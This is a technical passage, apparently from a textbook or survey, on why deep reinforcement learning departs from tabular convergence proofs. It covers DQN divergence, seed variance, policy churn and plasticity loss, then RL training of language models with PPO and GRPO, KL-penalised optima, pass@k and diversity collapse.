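Adding an action is much easier to handle, with update time polynomial in H and 1/ε. It can only raise the optimal values, so the algorithm needs to update earlier states only when a value has risen noticeably, which can happen only a limited number of times. That limit doesn't apply when an existing action changes, because values can then rise and fall indefinitely.

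These are worst-case results for tables. Papadimitriou and Peng conjecture that function approximation faces a similar limit, but they leave this open.

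## Deep networks learning Atari games and robot control

The rules of an Atari game stay the same while a program learns to play it, so the environment is stationary, but it has too many possible states for a table to hold a row for each. The number of possible 84 by 84 greyscale images has about 17,000 digits. DQN, which DeepMind researchers developed between 2013 and 2015, replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network and adds several techniques to restore some of what the table provided.

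### How DQN works

The algorithm repeats the steps below. The numbers come from the variant that van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) tested in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*.

1. The network receives the most recent screen images and computes a Q-value for each joystick action.
2. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, or a random action 1% of the time.
3. It stores the experience (the images, the action, the reward and the next images) in a *replay buffer*, which holds the latest million experiences.
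4. After every four actions, it draws 32 stored experiences at random. For each one it computes the usual Q-learning target, but takes the Q-value of the next state from the target network, the older copy of the weights.
5. It changes the weights slightly to bring the 32 estimates closer to their targets.
6. After every 2,500 actions, it copies the current weights into the target network.

Most of these devices correspond to a condition in the tabular proofs, and none of them fully restores it:

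| Condition in the proofs | What DQN does | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the full state | Combines several recent images, which makes movement visible | Anything that happened earlier |
| Every action gets endless updates in every state | Uses each experience about eight times and explores 1% of the time | States and actions the agent never reaches |
| An update changes a single value | Keeps the targets fixed for 625 updates | Each update still changes the estimates for other states |
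| Rewards are bounded | Cuts every reward to between −1 and 1 | The best policy for the cut rewards may not earn the highest score |
| Step sizes shrink | Keeps a small constant step size | The noise never averages out |

The replay buffer matters more for a network than for a table. Tabular Q-learning converges whatever the order of the experiences, but a network uses the same weights for every image. Consecutive images from a game are nearly identical, so a long series of updates on them would shift the weights to suit one scene at the expense of others. Drawing experiences at random from the buffer breaks up these series. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) adds that the network can learn from the same experience many times. The buffer also makes the mix of data change slowly, but much of the data comes from older policies, so learning becomes more off-policy.

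Each new copy of the target network roughly corresponds to one sweep of value iteration. A sweep through a table is guaranteed to shrink the largest error, but training a network is not, because the network fits the targets only on average over the stored experiences and may be far off in rare states.

In 2015, DQN learned to play 49 Atari games from only the screen and the score, using the same network design and settings for each. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an overview of the field, reports that DQN outperformed earlier algorithms and played about as well as a professional human tester. When the researchers switched off the replay buffer, its performance dropped severely, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*. Results varied widely between games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the human tester 100%, van Hasselt and colleagues' best variant of DQN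 scored 522% in Boxing after a fairly short training run, and 0% in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are as hard to find by chance as on the combination lock.

Newer methods have since replaced DQN. The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) reports that by 2020 a successor to DQN had played all 57 games of the standard collection successfully. PPO, a policy gradient method, became the "go-to" algorithm, according to *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and Ellis, 2024). Researchers still develop off-policy value learning, particularly for robots with many joints, as in *FlashSAC* (2026).

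### How often the estimates blow up

DQN has all three ingredients of the deadly triad, the combination that makes estimates grow without limit in Baird's counterexample. To find out how often this happens in practice, van Hasselt and colleagues trained 336 variants of DQN on 57 games, three times each, for a total of 57,456 runs. The variants differed in how they computed the target, how large the network was and how strongly they favoured stored experiences with large errors.

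Because rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, no true value could exceed 100. The researchers called it *soft divergence* when an estimate went beyond that limit. In no run did the estimates become infinite, but soft divergence was common:

| Variant | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, all settings | 61% |
| Q-learning, bootstrapping after one step | 94% |
| Q-learning, bootstrapping after ten steps | 21% |
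| Inverse double Q-learning | 33% |
| Double Q-learning | about 10% |

"Q-learning" here means the version without a target network. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate that follows ten steps of actual rewards has a weight of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, in the target, so its errors affect the target less. Double Q-learning uses the current network to choose the next action and the older copy to evaluate it, which reduces the overestimation caused by taking a maximum over noisy values. Inverse double Q-learning swaps these roles. It also reduces overestimation, but its targets use value estimates from the network being updated.

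Estimates often shot past a million and then typically fell back below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern by adding one parameter to a two-state example. The estimates are normally w and 2w, and they diverge. With an extra parameter u, they become w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), and the learner adjusts both w and u. As the estimates grow, so does u, which brings their ratio closer to 1. Suppose the first state leads to the second, the second leads back to itself, and the learner updates both equally often with γ = 0.99 and very small steps. Starting from w = 1 and u = 0, the estimates climb to about 2,300. By then the second is only about 2% larger than the first, so the updates that raise w no longer outweigh those that lower it, and both estimates shrink to zero, their true value.

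Runs in which the value estimates became unrealistically large, even temporarily, tended to score worse. Some Q-learning runs still played fairly well with estimates around 1,000, presumably because the estimates still ranked the actions correctly. Larger networks scored higher, but in plain Q-learning they also diverged more often (67% of runs, against 53% for small ones). The researchers had expected them to diverge less, because they thought a more flexible network would behave more like a table.

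The absence of infinite values does not rule out that the estimates were growing without limit, because they might not have had time to overflow. The runs were short, and they used Adam, an optimiser that limits how far each weight moves in one update to roughly the step size, however large the error is.

### Why the problem keeps changing

Even when the rules of a game are fixed, training makes the learning problem non-stationary. An agent learning Pong misses nearly every ball at first, so its replay buffer contains hardly any long rallies. Once it starts returning the ball, it sees situations for which its estimates are little more than guesses, and those guesses are used to compute the targets for the situations before them. Correcting the estimates changes the policy, which changes the data again. The network has to fit the new data and targets with weights shaped by training on earlier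 ones.

A table would still converge under these conditions because its entries are separate. A deep network has no separate entries, so it may not converge, and researchers have measured several of the consequences.

### The same algorithm with another random seed

A *random seed* is the number that determines all the random choices in a run, including the network's initial weights. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the seed. They used TRPO, a policy gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a standard statistical test, averaged over training, gave p = 0.0016.

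One striking split of ten runs into two groups of five shows that a comparison based on five runs can produce a "significant" difference where none exists. It doesn't show how typical that result is, because there are 126 possible splits. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

Design choices that the theory treats as details had even larger effects. These are PPO's average scores over five runs with three sizes of policy network, on HalfCheetah and on a one-legged robot called Hopper:

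| Units in each hidden layer | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 2,790 | 2,201 |
| 100, 50, 25 | 2,592 | 1,314 |
| 400, 300 | 61 | −1,180 |

The largest network has enough capacity, but Henderson and colleagues found that its updates changed the policy about 34 times as much as the smallest network's, measured by KL divergence, so settings that suited one network were wrong for the other. Even with the same network size, three published implementations of TRPO had average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah.

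### Following a noisy gradient

The convergence theorems for policy gradient methods assume exact gradients, or unbiased samples in very simple problems. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how good the gradient estimates are when PPO and TRPO control simulated robots. They approximated the true gradient with ten million state-action pairs and compared it with estimates from about 2,000, the usual number for one update. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

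The estimates correlated poorly with the true gradient, and sometimes the correlation was zero or negative. The estimates got worse on harder tasks and as training progressed, but the agents kept improving.

A formula in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) helps to explain how both can be true. For an estimate from B samples, the expected cosine similarity with the true gradient is about

c / √(1 + ν/B)

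Here ν measures the noise in a single sample, and c is the similarity between the average estimate and the true gradient. More samples reduce the noise but not the bias, so they can't raise the similarity above c.

*Task-optimal data-driven surrogate models for eNMPC via differentiable simulation and optimization* (2024) reports that, in one process-control problem, repeated PPO gradient estimates for the same policy had an average similarity of 0.22 with each other. If the estimates were unbiased and their noise independent, each would have a similarity of about 0.47 with the true gradient, and raising that to 0.9 would take about 15 times as many samples. At 0.47, a small step still gains about 47% as much as an exact step of the same length. Small gains can add up over thousands of updates, but Ilyas and colleagues say they don't know exactly why such poor estimates work.

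They also found signs of bias. PPO tries to increase a substitute for the expected return that is easier to estimate from recent data. Late in training, steps that raised the substitute often lowered the actual return, and for PPO this happened even with far more samples than usual. The *value network*, which estimates state values to reduce noise in the gradient, was off by about 50% from the true values. It fitted its training targets well, but those targets depended on its earlier estimates. Yet agents without a value network got almost ten times less reward. The proofs require neither accurate values nor this kind of noise reduction, so they give little guidance on how much either matters in practice.

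### Policy churn

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often a single update during training changes the greedy action, the one with the highest estimated value, in states from the replay buffer. In a typical run on Atari games, it changed in about 10% of states. A DQN agent that makes ten million updates therefore changes its greedy action about a million times in each state, on average. Since the agent updates once every 16 frames, the greedy action in a given state changes about once every three seconds of play.

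The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the action in 10% of states. The median guess was 1,000, but the researchers' measurements showed that it takes one update.

Learning a better policy requires far fewer changes of action than deep networks make. When Schaul and colleagues ran value iteration on small test problems, the greedy action changed no more than about once per state in total. When a deep network learned Pong, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states with each update after the score had stopped improving.

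They tested several explanations:

- Equivalent actions account for little of the churn, because most changes are not between actions with the same effect.
- Fixing the data, so that the policy no longer influenced them, left the churn high.
- Replacing bootstrapped targets with actual returns also left it high.
- Freezing the deeper part of the network, so that only a linear layer kept learning, reduced it dramatically.
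- An algorithm that widens the gaps between Q-values reduced it as well.

Schaul and colleagues conclude that churn probably comes from noisy updates to a network, each of which can affect the network's output for every state. They don't think it is the chattering seen in the small examples, because their networks should be flexible enough to represent any policy's values fairly well and because larger networks churned more. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how, in algorithms with a separate policy network, unintended changes in the values and in the policy can amplify each other.

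Churn may even be useful, because a policy that keeps changing tries many actions. Agents that stopped taking random actions after a short initial phase still learned many games well. When the researchers also made the agent act with the target network, which changes only every 120,000 frames, performance collapsed in most games. So part of the exploration that the proofs require came from churn, an unintended side effect.

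### Networks that stop learning

Tabular Q-learning can recover from any starting table. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues showed that a deep network may not recover from bad early training. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, using soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that learns both Q-values and a policy. One agent collected 100 experiences, made 100,000 updates on them and then trained normally. After almost a million new experiences, it still hadn't recovered.

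Nobody trains an agent like that in practice, but the far less extreme setting of nine updates per step also led to failure. To test whether the failing agent had simply collected useless data, Nikishin and colleagues gave its data to an agent with fresh weights. The new agent learned quickly and approached the best possible performance, which showed that the data were good enough but the old network couldn't learn from them.

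Their remedy was to reset part or all of the network at regular intervals and keep the replay buffer. These are the average scores after dropping the best and worst quarter of the results:

| Algorithm and benchmark | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| SAC, robot control | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, robot control from images | 569 | 762 |

The 95% confidence intervals overlap for SAC but not for the other two. An engineer can improve an agent by erasing part of what it has learned, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training steadily approaches an optimum.

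Nikishin and colleagues attribute the problem to overfitting on early data. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that later work has moved towards causes measurable inside the network, such as units that no longer respond and weights that keep growing. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) suggests that the primacy bias could be a case of *loss of plasticity*, a general decline in a network's ability to learn.

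Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, first demonstrated this decline without reinforcement learning. They trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of pictures apart. On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear model or worse, although the tasks were no harder.

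They then trained a simulated ant to walk with PPO. When the friction of the floor changed every two million steps, performance got worse after each change. PPO also failed when the friction never changed. Average performance over 30 runs rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become dormant. In common designs, a unit that outputs zero for every input also has a gradient of zero, so gradient descent can't revive it.

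Two changes largely prevented the collapse. One was *L2 regularisation*, which pulls all weights towards zero at each step. The other was *continual backpropagation*, which keeps resetting a tiny share of little-used units to random values and worked best with slight L2 regularisation. If training had stopped at three million steps, the agent would have looked like a success, so a score that has levelled off doesn't prove that an agent would keep it if training continued.

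### Steadier training

Researchers have since learned to avoid many of these failures, often by controlling how strongly an update in one state affects the others. If a small update corrects an error δ for one state-action pair, it changes the estimate for another pair by roughly the step size times δ times the inner product of the gradients of the two estimates. In a table, that product is zero for different pairs. In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) used this kind of approximation to examine when a deep Q-learning update is a contraction. The algorithm they built from this analysis learned stably without a target network and performed close to or better than the best methods of the time on simulated robots.

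Gallici and colleagues report the first proof that regularisation such as *LayerNorm* can make bootstrapped learning converge with off-policy data, without a target network or a replay buffer. LayerNorm rescales a layer's outputs to keep their average and spread fixed, whatever the size of the weights. Their algorithm, PQN, replaces the replay buffer with data collected from many copies of the game at once. The theorem addresses the instability of the deadly triad, but convergence of the estimates doesn't make the resulting policy optimal, as the examples with two parameters showed.

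More recent designs control the size of almost everything in the network. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the weights and internal features at a fixed length and rescales rewards as training proceeds. *FlashSAC* limits the size of weights, features and gradients. Both use a network that assigns probabilities to a fixed range of possible returns instead of outputting a single number. The estimate is the average of those returns, weighted by their probabilities, so it can't leave the range or explode in the way van Hasselt and colleagues looked for. It can still be wrong, as in the two-state example with capped estimates, where one settled at 99 when the true value was zero.

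*A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with several agents that learn from recorded data. It divides the errors by the overall scale of the values in each batch, so that growing values no longer lead to growing updates. This doesn't change the solution of the Bellman equation, because multiplying an error measure by a positive constant doesn't move its minimum. In the experiments, the scale of the values stayed steady throughout training, and the agents performed about as well as the experts who supplied the data.

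These methods also make larger networks practical, although *FlashSAC* names model capacity as one of the things that make bootstrapped errors worse. Dohare and colleagues found that popular techniques, including Adam and normalisation, increased the loss of plasticity in their experiments. This may be because, when a layer's output no longer depends on the size of its weights, the weights can keep growing, and a step of fixed length then changes their direction less and less. If so, the recent designs avoid the problem by fixing the size of the weights as well as normalising.

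Theory still lags behind this progress. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (March 2026) lists the lack of global convergence guarantees outside the tabular case as a weakness of these algorithms. It warns that they can settle on a suboptimal policy without any sign of having done so.

### A high score and a predictable policy

Steadier training makes scores more reliable, but it doesn't determine which policy produces them. Suppose an agent has to reach the top-left corner of an empty 10 by 10 grid in as few moves as possible. In 81 of the other 99 squares, moving up and moving left are equally good. So there are 2⁸¹ optimal deterministic policies, more than a septillion, and two of them can differ in all 81 of those squares.

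Schaul and colleagues use the term *null space* for the set of policies that have the same value in every state. If this set is large, the policy can keep changing without affecting the score, which probably explains how Pong agents can play almost perfectly while their preferred actions keep switching. The agent's final policy within this set depends on the seed and on the exact update at which training stops.

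The policies in a null space are equally good in every state. A test score can't establish this, because it reflects only the states the agent reaches during the test. Two agents with the same score may behave very differently in states that neither encountered, and one of them may behave badly there. Similarly, a policy can be optimal from one starting point without being optimal from every state.

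Once the weights are fixed, the policy no longer changes, so engineers can run it in any situation they can simulate and record what it does. But they can't derive its behaviour from the reward function and the training algorithm alone, as they could if training were certain to find a unique optimal policy.

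## Reinforcement learning on large language models

A large language model generates text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. This process is an MDP. The state is the user's prompt plus the text generated so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the current one with that token added. The reward usually comes at the end. For a maths problem, an automatic checker can give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

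With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible responses of 1,000 tokens to a single prompt. Each different text is a different state, so the states form a tree, as in the version of the combination lock where every sequence of presses led to a new state. An agent that knew nothing about the tree would have to try about half of all responses, on average, to find a single winning one. Language models can learn only because they start with a good policy: they have already been trained to imitate human text, so they give almost all of these responses a negligible probability.

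Some conditions of the tabular proofs hold better for language models than for Atari games. The text so far is the complete state, adding a token has no random effects, and a fixed checker scores answers the same way throughout training. A model that browses the web or talks to people loses these advantages. But the same weights produce the probabilities for every text, so no state has its own parameters. The model also can't try every token in every state. For example, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained models on 48,000 maths problems for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 responses to each. That makes 1.6 million responses, or about 34 per problem.

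An optimal policy writes a correct answer to every prompt, and there are many such policies. If the checker looks only at the final answer, any unfinished response with enough room left for a correct answer has an optimal value of 1, even if everything in it so far is wrong, because an optimal policy would start again and answer correctly. Q* is therefore nearly the same for all early tokens, which differ mainly in how likely the current model is to succeed after writing them.

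### PPO and GRPO

The two best-known training algorithms are both policy gradient methods. For efficiency, they use each batch of responses for several updates, which is reasonable only while the policy stays close to the one that wrote the batch. PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, therefore works with the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote it. It maximises the average of

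min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where A is the token's advantage, estimated with the help of a value network, and "clip" forces ρ into the given range. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage has nothing more to gain once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token with a negative advantage stops losing probability after a fall of 20%.

GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, does without the value network. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of response i is

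A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If four of 16 responses are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +3.87 and the others get −0.26. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

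Dividing by the standard deviation changes what the algorithm maximises. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p. In a large group, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and dividing the gradient of p by this number gives the gradient of 2 · arcsin(√p). GRPO therefore works to increase the average of that function, not of p. A model that solves each of two problems 75% of the time has a higher average success rate than one that solves the first always and the second 48% of the time, but GRPO's objective is higher for the second model. The difference matters only if shared weights mean that improving on one problem makes the model worse at another, and it may be small in practice. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared three ways of scaling the advantage, including no scaling, and found that they performed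 about equally well.

### The best policy under a penalty

Engineers often subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. This keeps the text fluent and limits how far the model can drift towards responses that the reward wrongly favours. Let π(y) be the probability of the complete response y to some prompt, and π₀(y) its probability under the reference model. The objective is then

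Σ_y π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ_y π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The second sum is the *KL divergence* of π from π₀, which is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

We can find the best policy exactly. Define

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z. If we substitute this for the reward in the objective, π₀ cancels and what remains is

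β · log Z − β · Σ_y π(y) · log(π(y) / π*(y))

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the sum is the KL divergence of π from π*, so π* is the only policy that maximizes the objective. Without the penalty, every policy that always answers correctly would be optimal.

Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer with probability 0.001, and the reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for all others. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the weight of the correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Its weight becomes 22.0, and the wrong answers have a combined weight of 0.999, so its probability is 22.0/23.0, or about 0.96. With β = 0.5, the factor is e², or about 7.4, and the probability is about 0.007.

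| β | Optimal probability, if the reference probability is 0.001 | If it is 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.000000007 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.00002 |
| 0.01 | almost exactly 1 | almost exactly 1 |

So a policy that fails more than 99% of the time can be optimal for the objective the engineers chose. If the reference model answers correctly with probability 0.001 and β = 0.5, a policy that always answers correctly would get a reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.5 × log 1,000, or about 3.45. At that reference probability, the optimal policy is right more than half the time only if β is below about 0.145.

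### An answer too rare to find

The formula describes the best policy but not how to reach it. If the correct answer has a probability of 10⁻⁹, a million samples will all miss it about 99.9% of the time, and even a billion will all miss it 37% of the time. With β = 0.01, the optimal policy would give this answer practically every time, but a learner that never sees the answer can't tell it from the wrong ones. All 16 responses in every group get zero reward, so GRPO makes no update.

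Computing the gradient exactly would hardly help. In a softmax table with one parameter per response, if the untrained model gives the correct answer with probability p of about 10⁻⁹, the gradient for that answer is p(1 − p), which is also about 10⁻⁹. The model is therefore very close to a point where the gradient is zero, even though it almost never solves the problem.

Shared weights invalidate the tabular proofs, but they can also help, because training on easier problems changes the model's behaviour on harder ones. If this training raises the probability of the rare correct answer from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁴, a million samples will contain about a hundred correct answers, which further training can reinforce directly. No theorem guarantees such an increase, so researchers have tried to measure how far reinforcement learning takes a model beyond what it could already produce.

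### Does training go beyond the base model?

The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts. A problem it solves with probability p contributes 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ on average. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for large k approximates the share of problems the model can solve at all.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these figures to 95% and 0.01%. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 47.5%, but pass@256 falls from 96% to 51%, because the model now rarely solves the second problem even in 256 attempts.

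Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning with the *base models* they started from on maths, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

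Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models had succeeded through lucky guesses, since a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. They read the solutions to the hardest problems in a set of school maths questions, those that a model solved in less than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. They also found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, and that it could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but adds no new ones. Training on a stronger model's written solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

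Two later studies support the first half of that conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a model, always picking its most likely next token, got wrong before training and right afterwards. When sampled 64 times on each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once.

The other study, *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), compared 20 published models with the models they had started from, on physics and maths problems. The starting models already wrote long chains of reasoning, and responses that reached the token limit counted as wrong. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in accuracy came from finishing within the limit. On a group of problems where the trained models did better at 4,000 tokens, they scored 0.68 and the starting models 0.44, but the starting models reached 0.80 with 64,000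 tokens. Problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to the gain. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, only about five held up when Yang checked them more closely. The main physics set leaves out problems that a similar model never solved, which limits how much new ability could show up, although Yang also checked the result on an unfiltered set.

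The second half of Yue and colleagues' conclusion, that training adds nothing new, is more doubtful. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already 1 to 14 decimal places, so further training on that problem can't raise the score but can make the model's answers less varied. When they followed individual problems during training, some that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number that it had solved became unsolvable.

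They then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would learn nothing from such problems, because it subtracts the group's average reward and all eight rewards are the same. But if a wrong answer gets a reward of −1 and the algorithm doesn't subtract the average, training makes each failed response less likely, which leaves more probability for other responses.

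Cheng and colleagues found that in most of their comparisons, especially in maths, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell. But on BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved, training on maths problems raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark. They also prove, for a simplified model with a fixed set of strategies, that changing only how often the model uses each strategy can raise or lower pass@k, so a higher pass@1024 does not prove that a model has learned a new strategy.

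Part of the disagreement is about what "beyond the base model" means. A softmax policy gives every response some probability, so with unlimited attempts the base model would solve every problem. Failing 256 times doesn't show that a problem is out of reach, since a model that solves it once in 1,000 attempts on average would still fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. Experiments can measure how much training raises a small probability. So far, most of the gains come from solutions that the base model finds within tens or hundreds of attempts. But if training raised the probability of a solution from 10⁻⁹ to one half, that would in practice be a new ability, even though the base model could already produce the solution.

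### Loss of variety

The penalised optimum multiplies the probabilities of all correct responses by the same factor. If two correct solutions have reference probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, their ratio stays at 9 to 1. Plain policy gradient doesn't preserve this ratio, because it raises the parameter of the more common solution faster. In a softmax table with these two solutions and one wrong answer, trained with exact gradients and very small steps, the ratio is about 238 to 1 when the policy reaches 99% accuracy. If training went on forever, the rarer solution would disappear without lowering the reward, since both solutions earn the full reward.

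A policy's entropy typically falls during this kind of training, which researchers call *entropy collapse*. Low entropy makes further learning harder because the model explores only through its own randomness. When 16 responses are nearly identical, they usually earn identical rewards, which leaves GRPO no differences in reward to learn from.

Several measurements show the loss of variety. Chen and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on a standard set of maths problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the last, pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Cheng and colleagues sorted solutions to 240 questions by the method they used. The average number of different methods in 16 attempts at a question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a method that was absent from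 the base model's 16 attempts. Many of these methods may have been rare rather than absent in the base model, since a method it uses 5% of the time is missing from 16 attempts 44% of the time.

Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the decline. With a penalty for diverging from the reference model (β = 0.001), pass@1 was about the same as without it, and pass@128 was much lower. The optimal policy under this penalty would have kept correct solutions in their original proportions, but training isn't guaranteed to reach that policy.

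Another remedy is to raise the upper limit in PPO's clipping but not the lower one, which lets the probabilities of rare tokens increase more. When both limits use ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping stops it, while one with a probability of 0.001 can only rise to 0.0012. Khatri and colleagues describe raising only the upper limit as a widespread default. They also found that dropping problems once the model solves them at least 90% of the time improved final performance.

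### Two versions of the same model

Policy gradient theorems assume that the data come from the policy that the algorithm is improving. Large training systems only approximate this. One group of processors generates responses while another updates the weights, and neither waits for the other, which avoids idle time. In Khatri and colleagues' preferred set-up, the weights being trained can be up to eight updates ahead of those generating the responses. The weights used for generation can also change in the middle of a response, so that different parts of it come from different policies.

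Even with identical weights, the two groups of processors compute slightly different probabilities because they run different software and round numbers differently. The ratio ρ therefore differs from 1 before any learning. These errors can compound, so that if each of 1,000 tokens is 0.1% too likely, the whole response is about 2.7 times too likely. Khatri and colleagues found that training is highly sensitive to these mismatches. Computing the last layer of the network with 32-bit numbers in both groups raised the estimated limit of the model's performance from 0.52 to 0.61. The fix mattered much less in their final recipe for the same model, which was more robust in other ways, but it helped again with a larger model.

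Rounding in the seventh decimal place would be irrelevant in a tabular proof, but here the precision of the arithmetic affected the final result about as much as the choice of algorithm did.

### What the proofs for GRPO cover

Most convergence results proved for GRPO only concern *stationary points*, where the gradient is zero. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) analyses Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. On average, its updates point in the direction of the true gradient. If the objective is smooth and the noise is bounded, the average squared length of the gradient over T updates is at most a constant divided by √T. Reducing this bound to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many updates.

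*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) also assumes a smooth objective and gradient estimates that are correct on average. The second assumption is hard to meet in practice, because clipping, outdated responses and division by the group's own standard deviation all introduce bias. *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* (2026) allows for such bias in a system that trains two sets of parameters in turn, but assumes that it doesn't build up enough to change the outcome. It also requires shrinking step sizes and parameters that stay bounded.

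A policy with a gradient of zero is optimal if it is a softmax table and the starting distribution covers every state, but not necessarily if it uses shared weights. A model can also have a gradient close to zero because it almost never succeeds, as in the example with a probability of 10⁻⁹.

*VSPO* (2026) proves that, when the list of possible responses is finite, GRPO gets within ε of the best reward after a number of updates proportional to log(1/ε). Each update multiplies the odds of the best response against any other by at least a fixed factor, however rare the best response is. This holds because the proof uses exact averages over all possible samples, so even a response with a probability of 10⁻⁹ gains from the first update. A real group of 16 samples would almost never contain that response.

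### Predicting the score

Although no theorem guarantees where training ends up, engineers can often predict its average score. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one graphics processor) on finding out how the score depends on the amount of computing C. They describe it with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the initial score, A is the score at which the curve flattens, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, close to the value for the paper's best recipe, twice C_mid gives 80% of the gain and four times C_mid gives 94%.

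They measured the score on 1,000 maths problems held out from the training set, with 16 attempts at each. For their largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000, and the actual scores followed it closely. Three runs of the same recipe gave values of A that agreed to within about 0.02. These results are far more regular than those of Henderson and colleagues, whose two groups of identical runs looked as if they came from different algorithms.

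The level A depends on the recipe, and some recipes that looked better at first had a lower A. The best recipe for the smaller model levelled off at about 0.61, whereas an optimal policy would score 1 if every problem had a correct answer that the checker accepts. A run can therefore converge predictably to a policy that fails on more than a third of the problems.

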